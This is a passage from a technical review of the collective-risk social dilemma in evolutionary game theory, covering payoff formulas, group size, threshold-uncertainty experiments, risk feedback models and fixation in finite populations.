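The extra term helps cooperators most when they are rare. In the example with groups of six, a threshold of three and c = 0.1, the critical risk falls from 0.29 to 0.26, and the equilibria change as follows:

| Risk r | Barrier, contribution always charged | Barrier, charged only if kept | Stable share, always charged | Stable share, charged only if kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
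| 0.5 | 20% | 13% | 63% | 64% |
| 0.75 | 15% | 7% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 13% | 4% | 72% | 73% |
| 1 | 12% | None | 74% | 74% |

As the risk rises, the stable mixture barely changes, but the barrier shrinks, and it disappears when loss is certain. At r = 1, the gains are 0, 0, 0.9B, −0.1B, −0.1B and −0.1B. Full defection is therefore unstable and the only mixed equilibrium is stable, as with the refund in a pledge drive. Rare cooperators again have only a tiny advantage, less than a thousandth of the endowment when 1 per cent of the population cooperate.

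This second formula is the older one. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2013) write in *The Increased Risk of Joint Venture Promotes Social Cooperation* that the Milinski experiment inspired a 2009 theoretical study by Wang and colleagues. Fontanari (2024), in *Cooperation in the face of crisis*, starts from payoffs that leave those who suffer the disaster with zero, whether or not they contributed, and arrives at the same equation for the population as Wang and colleagues. Santos and Pacheco, who do not cite the 2009 paper, subtract the contribution in every case. The two models describe the same situation and have nearly the same name, but they therefore make different predictions about whether a population of defectors can start to cooperate when disaster is otherwise certain.

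Fontanari also corrects Wang and colleagues, who had suggested that the game could have many mixed equilibria. He proves that the payoff gap has a single peak, so there are at most two. Counting the sign changes among the gains gives the same limit more quickly, since the gains never change sign more than twice.

The right formula depends on whether contributions come out of the wealth at stake. If they do, as in the 2008 experiment, a player who loses everything cannot lose the contribution a second time, so the older formula applies. If they don't, the formula of Santos and Pacheco makes sense. For example, a farmer who spends a month building a dam loses that month whether or not a flood then destroys the harvest.

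Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2014) develop the second case in *Solving the collective-risk social dilemma with risky assets*. Their farmers expect a harvest worth b and can also lose assets worth a, such as houses and stock, so a failed dam may cost them more than the harvest is worth. The pivotal gain becomes r(b + a) − c, where c is again an amount. A large stake therefore has the same effect as a high risk. In groups of five with a threshold of three, a cost of 0.1b and a risk of 0.2, cooperation is possible only when a exceeds a third of b. When a equals b, the population settles at 71 per cent cooperators if it starts above 29 per cent.

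Later papers have mostly kept both the formula of Santos and Pacheco and the original story. In *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026), for example, players lose their "remaining endowment" but cooperators pay c in every case. At moderate risk, this mismatch has little effect on where a cooperating population settles. But it matters for claims about how cooperation starts under high risk, because much or all of the barrier to cooperation may come from charging cooperators money they no longer have.

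### Small groups and large ones

The choice of formula also matters in large groups. Santos and Pacheco consider both a fixed threshold and one that grows in proportion to the group, and find that large groups cooperate less in either case. For a fixed threshold this agrees with the results of Nöldeke and Peña. Suppose instead that half the members must contribute, with c = 0.1. The risk needed to sustain any cooperation is then:

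| Group size | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contribution always charged** | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.86 | Impossible |
| **Charged only if kept** | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

In a large group, one player's contribution rarely decides whether the group reaches its target, whatever the others do. In a group of 96 that needs 48 contributors, a player is pivotal only if exactly 47 of the 95 others contribute, and the chance of that never exceeds about 8 per cent. Contributing a tenth of the endowment is then not worthwhile, even if missing the target means certain loss of the whole endowment.

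Fontanari shows that, under the older formula, the critical risk approaches 1 as groups grow but never reaches it, so some cooperation survives in groups of any size when disaster is certain without enough cooperation. He also rejects Wang and colleagues' conclusion that larger groups can help cooperation emerge in that case, because the stable share of cooperators falls as groups grow.

Cooperation survives in very large groups but benefits almost no one. By Fontanari's approximation, when half the members must contribute and c is 0.1, the stable share of contributors tends to about 47 per cent. That is just below the half that each group needs, and the share in a very large group is almost always close to the population average, so nearly all groups fail and nearly everyone loses everything. Contributors persist because, in a group that loses everything, contributors and defectors both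 end up with nothing.

Santos and Pacheco conclude from the advantage of small groups that several local agreements may do more for the climate than a world summit. Pacheco, Vasconcelos and Santos (2014), in *Climate change governance, cooperation and self-organization*, repeat the advice and recommend dividing the task among many small to medium-sized groups that see the risk as high. The arithmetic supports the claim about group size. The step to climate policy is weaker, because in the model a group that reaches its target is safe even if every other group fails. This assumption suits villages that each build their own dam, but countries share one atmosphere, so a region that cuts its emissions remains exposed to what the others emit. If safety depends on total emissions, the group whose size matters is the whole population, however many agreements its members sign.

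## Experiments on collective risk, and uncertainty about the threshold

In 2008, Milinski and colleagues had 30 groups of six students play the collective risk game for real money. Each student started with €40 and, in each of ten rounds, put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. After every round, the students could see what each of the others in their group had given. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the students kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, the whole group lost that money with a known probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent.

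| Risk of loss | Groups that reached €120 | Each keeps if everyone gives €20 | Each keeps on average if nobody gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

More groups reached the target when the risk was higher, as the model predicts. But students clearly gained from reaching it only when the risk was 90 per cent. At 10 per cent they did better by giving nothing, so the last row does not show a failure to cooperate. The first row is puzzling because half the groups failed although success was worth €16 to each member. The failed groups fell only a little short, so their members gave away nearly half their money and then risked losing the rest.

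Ten groups per treatment is also a small sample. If the risk had no effect, chance would still produce a difference as large as 5 against 1 about one time in seven, and one as large as 5 against 0 about one time in thirty.

### Ten rounds instead of one

In the closest yes-or-no version of this experiment, players give either €20 or nothing, so all six must contribute to reach the target. With c = 0.5 and players who can lose only what they have kept, the payoff gap at a risk of 90 per cent is B(0.45x⁵ − 0.05). Cooperation then takes over if more than 64 per cent of the population cooperates at the start. At the two lower risks, defectors earn more in every mixed population. The model therefore reproduces the order of the results, but the students played a different game, in which they could give more or less than a fair share, chose ten times, and knew what the others had done.

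These differences matter most near the end. Suppose the account holds €116 before the last round, the risk is 90 per cent, and a player has €22 left. If nobody else gives, she can still reach the target by giving €4, and she keeps €18 instead of the €2.20 she would keep on average by giving nothing. If the account holds only €90, the target is out of reach, and giving €4 lowers her payoff by an average of €0.40. A player can therefore sometimes work out whether her contribution is pivotal, which she would have to guess in the one-shot game.

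Experiments of this kind can therefore test whether people make up for one another's shortfalls, and whether early generosity and announcements help. They do not test the replicator equation, because each group plays once and nobody can copy a higher earner in another group. A group that misses the target has failed to coordinate, which is different from the share of cooperators in a population falling below its tipping point.

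### Pledges and unequal wealth

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, kept the €40 endowment, the ten rounds and the €120 target, and set the risk at 50 per cent. In their 40 groups, a computer made the contributions for the first three rounds. In half the groups it took €2 a round from every player. In the other half it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so the poor players entered the fourth round with €28 and the rich players with €40. In some groups, players could also make non-binding pledges about how much they would give, before the fourth round and again after the seventh.

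| Groups that reached the target | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal wealth** | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| **Unequal wealth** | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Even without pledges, the equal groups did better than those of Milinski and colleagues at the same risk, perhaps because of the forced start. A player who has already lost €6 can end with €20 by giving €2 in each remaining round, or with an average of €17 if nobody gives any more. At the start of the original game, these two outcomes were worth the same. For the poor players they were still equal after the forced start, at €14 each, so the poor gained from success only if the rich gave more than €2 a round.

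In the successful groups the rich did so, giving an average of €3.17 in the fourth round, against €2.06 in the failing groups. By the end of the game, rich and poor in the successful groups had each given about €20. In the failing groups the rich gave €12.83 in total and the poor €18.17. Tavoni and colleagues conclude that early leadership by the rich is decisive. That may be right, but the rich players chose how much to give, and groups with more cooperative members would both give more at the start and succeed more often.

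The effect of pledges, which they call dramatic, is also less certain than it looks. In total, 13 of 20 groups succeeded with pledges and 7 of 20 without. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in nine. The evidence that inequality does harm is even weaker.

### Who makes up the shortfall

A larger experiment shows how groups with free-riders succeed. For *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti ran the original game in early 2023 with 90 groups in Nottingham, in pounds and at a risk of 90 per cent. Two thirds of the groups also had intermediate targets. If one of these groups was behind schedule after rounds two, four, six or eight, each member lost money. The loss was £1 every time in some groups, and £1, £4, £8 and £16 in others.

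Staying on schedule cost nothing extra, since the group needed the money for the final target anyway. Yet only 21 of these 60 groups met all four intermediate targets. Most groups reached the final target in all three conditions, and the losses did not change how often they did so.

About 35 per cent of the players gave less than £20, and their first-round contributions predicted their totals fairly well. Many of the others made up for them. In the two conditions with intermediate targets, more than half of those who gave at least the fair share exceeded it. Milinski and Innocenti call the low contributors "extortioners", after strategies for repeated games that leave an opponent no better reply than to accept an unfair split. The data don't show that these players were using such a strategy, because the label was applied after the game to anyone who gave less than £20, which would include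 players who ignored the others or expected the group to fail.

Their account of the incentives is sound, though. A player who covers the last few missing pounds earns less than a free-rider in her group but more than she would by letting the group fail. But when four or five of the six gave too little, the rest could hardly ever close the gap. One group with four low contributors succeeded because its other two members gave £40 and £28. The member who gave £40 kept nothing, which self-interest cannot explain. The money in the account paid for planting trees, which may have been part of the reason.

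### An uncertain loss and an uncertain threshold

All these players knew exactly how much their group had to collect. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know this. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to twenty chips for a common pool, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1, and every chip returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, every member lost a further sum. The students first made a non-binding proposal for the group total and a non-binding pledge of chips, and then chose once how many to buy.

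| Loss per player | Chips needed | Average bought | Groups that made themselves safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| €15 | 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Between €10 and €20 | 150 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| €15 | Between 100 and 200 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Between €10 and €20 | Between 100 and 200 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Where a range appears, every value in it was equally likely, and a spinning wheel picked one after the students had chosen. Uncertainty about the loss did not harm cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold halved contributions. Sixteen of the 20 groups bought so few chips that they were sure to suffer the loss. The other four still had at least an 80 per cent chance of suffering it, and all four did.

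Talk did not help these groups. They proposed higher totals than groups that knew the threshold (166 chips against 152 when only the threshold was uncertain) and pledged slightly more, but about four in five players then bought less than they had pledged. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of players bought at least what they had pledged. Two of those groups still failed to reach the threshold, each because one player bought far less than pledged.

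The result for the uncertain loss is what we would expect if players care only about expected payoffs. A pivotal player compares the cost of contributing with the average loss she avoids, so the spread around that average does not affect her choice. The same is true of an uncertain risk r in the collective risk game, as long as players choose before they learn the value of r.

But the experiment was an easy test of this claim. If the others each buy fifteen chips, a player who does the same pays €6, gets €0.75 back and avoids the loss. She gains €9.75 if the loss is €15, and still gains €4.75 if it is only €10, so buying the chips is better than refusing for every loss in the range. A range from €0 to €30, which has the same average, would have been a harder test because some of the possible losses would not be worth avoiding.

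### How an unknown threshold makes the gap constant

The threshold matters in a different way, because it determines who is pivotal. Go back to the yes-or-no game with N players, an endowment B, a contribution cB and a risk r. Suppose that the threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to N, and that players choose before they learn it. If k of the others contribute, one more contribution decides the outcome only if the threshold happens to be k + 1. The chance of that is 1/N, whatever k is. Therefore

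d_k = B(r/N − c) for every k,

and the payoff gap, which is an average of these gains, is the same number:

g(x) = B(r/N − c).

The collective risk game is now equivalent to a linear public goods game with multiplication factor F = r/c. Each contribution of cB lowers every member's expected loss by rB/N, just as the same contribution to the public good would raise every member's payoff.

With N = 6, r = 1 and c = 0.2, the gap is −B/30, so defection takes over from any mixed start and everyone loses everything. If the players knew the threshold was three, a population with more than 20 per cent cooperators at the start would settle at 63 per cent, and about 86 per cent of groups would succeed.

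An unknown threshold can sometimes help cooperation. If c is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the constant gap is +B/15, and cooperation takes over from any mixed start. With a known threshold of three, cooperation would die out if it started below 12 per cent. A lone contributor cannot be pivotal when the group needs three, but she has one chance in six of being pivotal when it might need only one.

Partial uncertainty lies in between. The gap is then the average of the gaps for the thresholds that are possible. For groups of six with c = 0.1, and equally likely thresholds in each row:

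| Possible thresholds | Cooperation possible above a risk of | Outcome at r = 0.4 | Outcome at r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 58% cooperate, from starts above 24% | 69% cooperate, from starts above 15% |
| 2 to 4 | 0.36 | 53% cooperate, from starts above 25% | 72% cooperate, from starts above 11% |
| 1 to 5 | 0.50 | Everyone defects | 78% cooperate, from any start |
| 1 to 6 | 0.60 | Everyone defects | Everyone cooperates |

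When the range of possible thresholds is wider, cooperation requires a higher risk. But once the risk is high enough, the wider range also removes the tipping point and leaves more people cooperating. The outcome depends on whether the loss, divided evenly among the possible thresholds, is at least as large as the cost of one contribution.

In the 2012 experiment, each chip within the range of 100 to 200 lowered the chance of a €15 loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15. With the €0.05 return, an expensive chip brought its buyer €0.20 but cost €1, so it was not worth buying, however many chips the others had bought within that range. Each of the ten cheap chips cost its buyer only €0.05 on balance and gave the other nine players €0.45 between them. This probably explains why students bought chips, although theory predicts they would buy none, and why the most common purchase was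 exactly ten.

### How narrow the range must be

The same arithmetic predicts where cooperation breaks down. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, used the same chips and the same €15 loss but varied the range of possible thresholds. An expensive chip pays for itself only if that range is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 16 chips.

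| Chips needed | Buyer's gain from one expensive chip within the range | Groups that made themselves safe | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Not applicable | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | +€0.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | −€0.20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | −€0.45 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | −€0.80 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Groups stop succeeding where the gain changes sign. The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss, while no group facing a range of 140 to 160 escaped it. This strongly supports the theory, because a small change in the range was enough to change the outcome. However, the results in the first and last rows match those of the 2012 experiment so closely that they appear to come from the same sessions, so they are not a replication.

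*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) provides independent evidence from a ten-round game played in Australia by groups of six. Each player had $40 and lost 90 per cent of what they had left if the group missed the threshold. When players knew the threshold was $120, groups gave $119 on average, and 9 of 10 groups reached it. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, groups gave $101 on average, and only 3 of 10 gave at least $120. Dannenberg and colleagues had earlier run an experiment with the same two treatments and found averages of €121 and €101.

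The direction of the effect is therefore supported, but it is less clear that cooperation collapsed. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that a group facing the wide range does best by giving about $107 in total, since guaranteeing safety would take all its money. Self-interested players would give about $11. The groups gave close to $107, and most of those that "failed" to give $120 had no good reason to give that much. The comparison is also weaker because players were not randomly assigned to the known-threshold treatment, whose sessions took place after the others.

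Halfway through the game, some groups learned that the range had narrowed. News that the threshold lay between $84 and $156 made little difference. News that it lay between $108 and $132 clearly raised contributions in the second half, and 7 of 10 groups reached $120. With so few groups, the difference between 7 and 3 is not statistically significant.

In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell ran a much larger experiment online, with 150 groups of five randomly assigned to six treatments. Each player had 40 tokens and again stood to lose 90 per cent of the tokens they had left.

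| Tokens needed | Benchmark | Groups that reached the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 50 to 150 | 100 | 80% |
| 150 | 150 | 64% |
| 100 to 200 | 150 | 28% |

Uncertainty clearly did harm only when the threshold was high; at the lower threshold, it had no significant effect on contributions. In the third row, more than a third of groups failed even though they knew the threshold exactly. A known threshold makes coordination possible, but players also need enough incentive to contribute. Equal shares of 150 tokens leave each player with 10, compared with 4 if nobody gives anything, so success is worth only 6 tokens to each player, compared with 16 at a threshold of 100.

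In the remaining two treatments, players started with a threshold range of 50 to 150 tokens and learned halfway through that the threshold was really around 150. They gave much more from then on, but by that point they had too much left to contribute, and only 28 to 36 per cent of groups reached 150 tokens. This was about the same share as among groups that faced the range of 100 to 200 from the beginning.

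The deadline can also be uncertain. In *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) found that players who did not know the deadline for reaching the target responded more to what others in their group gave, and that contributions became more polarised.

### Paying to find out

If uncertainty can ruin cooperation, players might want to pay to reduce it. Zhou and colleagues model this for uncertainty about the risk, which in each game is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Some players pay to learn the risk, then contribute only if it reaches a level they won't tolerate. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) examines paying to reduce uncertainty about the threshold, and includes misinformation among the sources of that uncertainty.

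A player may gain little from learning the risk before she decides whether to contribute. Suppose c = 0.1 and she expects to be pivotal 30 per cent of the time. If she knows only that the risk averages 0.5, she contributes and gains 0.05B. If she can learn the risk first, she contributes only when it exceeds one third, and her average gain rises to 0.067B. She should therefore pay no more than 1.7 per cent of her endowment for this information. A player who is sure to be pivotal should pay even less, about 0.5 per cent, because she would contribute at almost any risk and the information would rarely change her decision.

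This calculation treats the other players' choices as independent of the risk, but in the model of Zhou and colleagues they depend on it, because everyone who pays to learn the risk learns the same number. Informed players with the same tolerance therefore all contribute or all refuse. If a group of six such players needs three contributors, either all six contribute, three more than necessary, or none do and the group fails.

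### When cooperation changes the risk

So far the risk has been fixed, or drawn at random. A different group of models lets it depend on what people do. In Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2023), in *Coevolutionary dynamics via adaptive feedback in collective-risk social dilemma game*, the fraction of cooperators x and the risk r change together. With the endowment set to 1, their simpler version is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[rΓ(x) − c]/ε

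dr/dt = r(1 − r)[u(1 − x) − x],

where Γ(x) is again the chance of being pivotal. The first equation is the replicator equation for the collective risk game. The constant ε sets how fast behaviour changes relative to the risk. In the second equation, defectors push the risk up at a rate u and cooperators push it down, so the risk rises when fewer than u/(1 + u) of the population cooperate and falls when more do.

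The two can come to rest together only where x = u/(1 + u) and r = c/Γ(x). For groups of six with a threshold of three and c = 0.1, a population that starts with enough cooperators and enough risk ends as follows:

| u | Share of cooperators | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 74% | 1 |

The first row is surprising because cooperation disappears when defectors raise the risk only slowly. This happens because a contribution is most likely to be pivotal when 40 per cent of the population cooperate. Above that level, a fall in cooperation makes each contribution more likely to matter, which helps cooperators recover, but below it a fall makes each contribution less likely to matter, so cooperation falls further. With u = 0.5, the risk keeps dropping as long as more than a third of the population cooperate, so people contribute less and cooperation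 falls below 40 per cent. The risk then climbs again, but too late for cooperation to recover. In general, the resting point is stable when u/(1 + u) exceeds (M − 1)/(N − 1).

At exactly that boundary, here u = 2/3, Liu and colleagues report a stable limit cycle, in which cooperation and risk rise and fall for ever and nearby populations are drawn into the same rhythm. For the equations above, this seems to be a mistake. Write s for r/(1 − r) and a for (N − M)c/ε. At the boundary, the quantity

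s^(−a)/Γ(x) + (a/c)∫ s^(−a)/(1 + s) ds

stays constant over time. A population near the resting point therefore circles it at whatever distance it started from, and is not drawn to any particular cycle. With u slightly higher it spirals inwards, and with u slightly lower it spirals outwards. A cycle that needs one exact value of u is not something to expect in a real population.

Liu and colleagues also find that full defection at maximum risk is stable however strong the feedback is. This holds only because their model, like Santos and Pacheco's, subtracts cooperators' contributions from their payoffs even when they have lost everything in the disaster. Without this subtraction, a few remaining cooperators would slowly spread.

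In their second version, the risk follows an S-shaped response instead of a steady one, falling when cooperation is above a level T and rising when it is below. They find the same outcomes, with T in place of u/(1 + u), and conclude that the existence of feedback matters more than its form. But the results depend heavily on assumptions that both versions share. The risk always climbs to certainty if nobody cooperates, even when u is tiny. It also responds to cooperation in the whole population, while each group's outcome still depends only on its own contributions. Liu and colleagues support the two forms with examples such as vaccination and the death rate from COVID-19 in India, but they do not estimate u, T or ε from any data.

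It is also unclear whether these models describe the real risk or the risk people perceive. People act on perceived risk, which may not follow the real one. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* lets perceived risk change as countries adopt and carry out climate policies. Perceived risk could move in the opposite direction to real risk, for instance if people stop worrying because nothing has happened yet.

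Two Spanish experiments come closest to testing the feedback. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* reanalyses their data. Groups of six played one round a day for 28 days. Each player received 100 points a day, and the group had to contribute a total of 300 or risk losing that day's earnings. The experimenters set the risk themselves because they wanted to know how a change in risk affects social norms. To test the feedback, an experiment would have to let each day's contributions determine the next day's risk.

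## Finite populations: fixation, coexistence and rare mutation

In an infinite population, the type that earns more always spreads, and a stable mixture lasts forever. In a population of ten or a hundred, chance also matters, so a type can die out even though it earns more. Even a mixture that selection protects will eventually end if nothing reintroduces the type that dies out.

### Copying with mistakes

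Most models of finite populations use the Fermi rule, named after a function from statistical physics. In each step, a randomly chosen individual looks at another and copies that individual's behaviour with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β × difference)),

where the difference is the other's payoff minus one's own, and β is the intensity of selection. If the other earns 1 more, the chance of copying is 50 per cent at β = 0, 73 per cent at β = 1 and 99.3 per cent at β = 5. People therefore sometimes copy someone who earns less.

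With two types, the number of cooperators j describes the whole population. It runs from 0 to Z and changes by at most one per step, rising when a defector copies a cooperator and falling when a cooperator copies a defector. A defector is as likely to look at a cooperator as a cooperator is to look at a defector, so the odds that the next change is a rise depend only on the payoff gap δ_j and are e^(βδ_j) to 1. If copying is the only way to change type, a population that reaches j = 0 or j = Z stays there.

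As Z grows, the effects of chance average out, and for small β the process approaches the replicator equation.

### Nobody plays against themselves

In a finite population of size Z, the donation game's gap is −(c + b/(Z − 1)) instead of −c, because a cooperator has one fewer cooperator among the other Z − 1 individuals than a defector does. With b = 2 and c = 1, the gap is −1.22 in a population of ten and −1.02 in a population of a hundred. Even when c = 0, cooperators earn less than defectors, because a cooperator's help goes only to her competitors. *Strategy abundance in 2×2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (Antal, Nowak and Traulsen, 2008) shows that such corrections disappear if individuals can also play against themselves.

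A similar correction applies to the collective risk game. Take one cooperator and one defector. With probability (N − 1)/(Z − 1), the cooperator's group includes the defector, so they share its fate and differ only by the contribution cB. Otherwise her contribution can make a difference between them, if she is pivotal. The gap is thus

δ_j = B[r × (Z − N)/(Z − 1) × (chance of being pivotal) − c],

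where the chance of being pivotal is the probability that M − 1 of her co-players contribute when all N − 1 of them come from the other Z − 2 individuals. For groups of six in a population of 50, the new factor is 0.9 and changes little. It matters a great deal when one group contains most of the population.

### Fixation with a constant gap

Let φ_j be the probability that cooperators eventually take over when there are j of them. Since the next change leads to either j + 1 or j − 1, φ_j is an average of φ_(j+1) and φ_(j−1), weighted by the chances of a rise and a fall. Rearranging gives

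φ_(j+1) − φ_j = e^(−βδ_j)(φ_j − φ_(j−1)).

Each additional cooperator therefore raises the chance of a takeover by e^(−βδ_j) times as much as the previous one did. The first increment, from φ_0 = 0 to φ_1, is the fixation probability of a single cooperator, ρ_C. All Z increments add up to 1 because φ_Z = 1.

If the gap is a constant δ, the increments are ρ_C, ρ_C q, ρ_C q² and so on, with q = e^(−βδ). Summing this geometric series gives

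ρ_C = (1 − e^(−βδ))/(1 − e^(−βδZ)).

Traulsen and Hauert point out that this formula also applies to a mutant whose fitness is always e^(βδ) times that of the others. For a single defector in a population of cooperators, δ changes sign.

The benchmark for these probabilities is 1/Z, the chance that any one individual's type takes over when copying ignores payoffs. If the gap is constant and not zero, exactly one type has a probability above 1/Z. The cooperators' probability, ρ_C, is 1/Z divided by the average of 1, q, q², ..., q^(Z−1), which is below 1 if q is below 1 and above 1 if q is above 1. For defectors, 1/q replaces q, so the average is on the other side of 1.

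### Fixation with a varying gap

When the gap varies, the increments no longer form a geometric series. Each one is the product of all the factors before it, which leaves

ρ_C = 1/(1 + Σ exp[−β(δ_1 + δ_2 + ... + δ_k)]),

where the sum runs over k from 1 to Z − 1. The order of the gaps matters, because δ_1 appears in every term and δ_(Z−1) only in the last.

The ratio of the two fixation probabilities is much simpler. A lone defector takes over if Z − 1 cooperators fail to, so its chance ρ_D is the final increment, 1 − φ_(Z−1). That increment is ρ_C multiplied by every factor in turn. Hence

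ρ_C/ρ_D = exp[β(δ_1 + δ_2 + ... + δ_(Z−1))],

and only the sum of the gaps matters.

In the snowdrift game with b = 3 and c = 2, the payoffs are R = 2, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 0. In a population of ten with j cooperators, a cooperator averages [2(j − 1) + (10 − j)]/9 and a defector averages 3j/9, so the gap is δ_j = (8 − 2j)/9. For one to nine cooperators, the gaps in ninths are 6, 4, 2, 0, −2, −4, −6, −8 and −10. They sum to −18 ninths, or −2, so the ratio is e^(−2β). The gap is zero at four cooperators out of ten, while an infinite population settles at half cooperators.

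The sum is −2 in a population of any size. In general it equals Z(R + S − T − P)/2 − (R − P), and the first term is zero here because the infinite population's mixture is exactly half cooperators and half defectors. The remaining term, −(R − P), favours defectors and again arises because nobody plays against themselves.

| | Donation game (b = 2, c = 1): cooperator | Donation game: defector | Snowdrift game: cooperator | Snowdrift game: defector |
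|---|---|---|---|---|
| **β = 0.1** | 5.4% | 16.3% | 10.3% | 12.6% |
| **β = 1** | 0.001% | 71% | 7.1% | 53% |

These are the chances that a single individual's type takes over a population of ten. The chance would be 10 per cent if selection were neutral. In the donation game, one type always exceeds 10 per cent and the other falls below it. In the snowdrift game, both types exceed it at β = 0.1. At β = 1, a lone cooperator's chance is below 10 per cent. She has an advantage at first, but to complete the takeover cooperators must overcome payoff gaps as large as −10/9.

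Antal and colleagues show that in two-player games, the sign of the sum also determines which type is more common in the long run when individuals sometimes switch type at random, provided that switches in either direction are equally likely. This holds for any switching rate and any β. In one of their examples, a snowdrift game with T = 11, R = 10, S = 3 and P = 1, the sum is Z/2 − 9, so cooperators are more common in populations of 19 or more and defectors in populations of 17 or fewer.

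For the collective risk game, the sum is B[r(Z − N)/N − c(Z − 1)], which does not depend on the threshold M. Changing M shifts the number of cooperators at which a player is most likely to be pivotal, but the chance of being pivotal, summed over all values of j, stays the same. In a large population the average gap is close to B(r/N − c), which is the constant gap that arises when players know nothing about the threshold.

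### The one-third law

When selection is weak, the formula for ρ_C simplifies to

ρ_C ≈ 1/Z + (β/Z²)[(Z − 1)δ_1 + (Z − 2)δ_2 + ... + δ_(Z−1)].

A lone cooperator has a better than neutral chance of taking over if the sum in brackets is positive. The weights in this sum fall linearly from the first gap to the last. Early gaps count most because every attempted takeover passes through the early stages, while few reach the late ones. In a large population, the weights fall to zero and the weighted average of x is 1/3. In a two-player game the gap is linear in x, so its weighted average is the gap at x = 1/3.

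Martin Nowak and colleagues published the one-third law in 2004. Under weak selection, a single cooperator has a better than neutral chance of taking over a large population if cooperators earn more than defectors when cooperators make up a third of it. The same holds for a single defector if defectors earn more than cooperators when defectors make up a third, at x = 2/3. Weak selection here means that Zβ is well below 1.

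In the snowdrift game with gap 1 − 2x, cooperators are ahead by 1/3 at x = 1/3 and defectors are ahead by 1/3 at x = 2/3, so both types have a better than neutral chance of fixation. In the stag hunt with gap x − 0.4, cooperators are behind at x = 1/3 and defectors are behind at x = 2/3, so neither type has this advantage. A constant gap has the same sign at both points, so exactly one type has it.

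Traulsen and Hauert also state the law in words for games with a stable mixture, but they seem to have made a mistake. They require the mixture to lie more than two thirds of the way from the type to be replaced, whereas their own formula gives one third. The two versions give different answers for the snowdrift game, whose mixture is halfway. The values for β = 0.1 in the table agree with the formula.

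In larger groups the payoff gap is a nonlinear function of the cooperator fraction x, so its weighted average no longer equals its value at x = 1/3. In the collective risk game with groups of six, a threshold of three and c = 0.1, cooperators earn more than defectors at x = 1/3 when the risk exceeds 0.30, but the weighted average is positive only when the risk exceeds 0.525. Above 0.525, cooperators are more likely to fix than a neutral type. Defectors are more likely to fix than a neutral type when the risk is below 0.7, so both types have this advantage between 0.525 and 0.7.

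### How long a mixture lasts

Fixation probabilities do not measure how long fixation takes. At β = 1 in a population of 100, a single defector among snowdrift cooperators has a 55 per cent chance of eventually taking over. But defectors first spread until the population reaches its stable mixture, and then one type has to disappear by chance.

To lose its cooperators, a population at the mixture has to move against selection all the way down to zero. The odds against each step multiply, so the gaps in the exponent add up. Their sum from the edge to the mixture is 1.3 for Z = 10, 11.3 for Z = 50 and 23.8 for Z = 100, which is close to Z/4 in large populations. The waiting time grows roughly like e raised to β times this sum:

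| Population size | Times each person compares payoffs, on average, before one type disappears (β = 1) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30 |
| 50 | 240,000 |
| 100 | 43 billion |

Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, prove that this exponential growth is general for games with a stable mixture. They use the Moran process, in which individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoffs and each newborn replaces a random individual. Traulsen and Hauert report the same result for the Fermi rule. When one type always earns more, or when the mixed equilibrium is unstable, the number of steps to fixation grows only like Z ln Z, compared with about Z² under neutral copying. In large populations, fixation is therefore faster than under neutral copying if the payoff gap is constant, but much slower if the game has a stable mixture.

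Antal and Scheuring also found that successful takeovers by cooperators and by defectors take the same time on average, however much their probabilities differ. Every path from one cooperator to Z cooperators has a matching reversed path for defectors. The probabilities of the two paths differ by the same factor for every pair, so the average duration is the same for both types.

All these results assume a fixed population size, which is a limitation when cooperation affects survival. In *Stochastic evolutionary games in dynamic populations*, Huang, Hauert and Traulsen (2015) let individuals compete to the death, with higher payoffs making survival more likely. The whole population can then die out, though this risk is lower for cooperators than for defectors. The stable mixture also changes. If we add 1 to each snowdrift payoff, because their model requires positive payoffs, the stable share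 of cooperators is 86 per cent instead of 50. The population at this mixture is 7 per cent smaller than a population of cooperators alone, although Huang and colleagues write that games with a stable mixture have their largest population there.

### How rare must mutation be?

People also try things that nobody around them is doing. Models represent this as mutation. At each step, the chosen individual switches type with probability μ and otherwise considers whether to copy somebody. The population then never settles permanently, so we ask how much time it spends in each composition.

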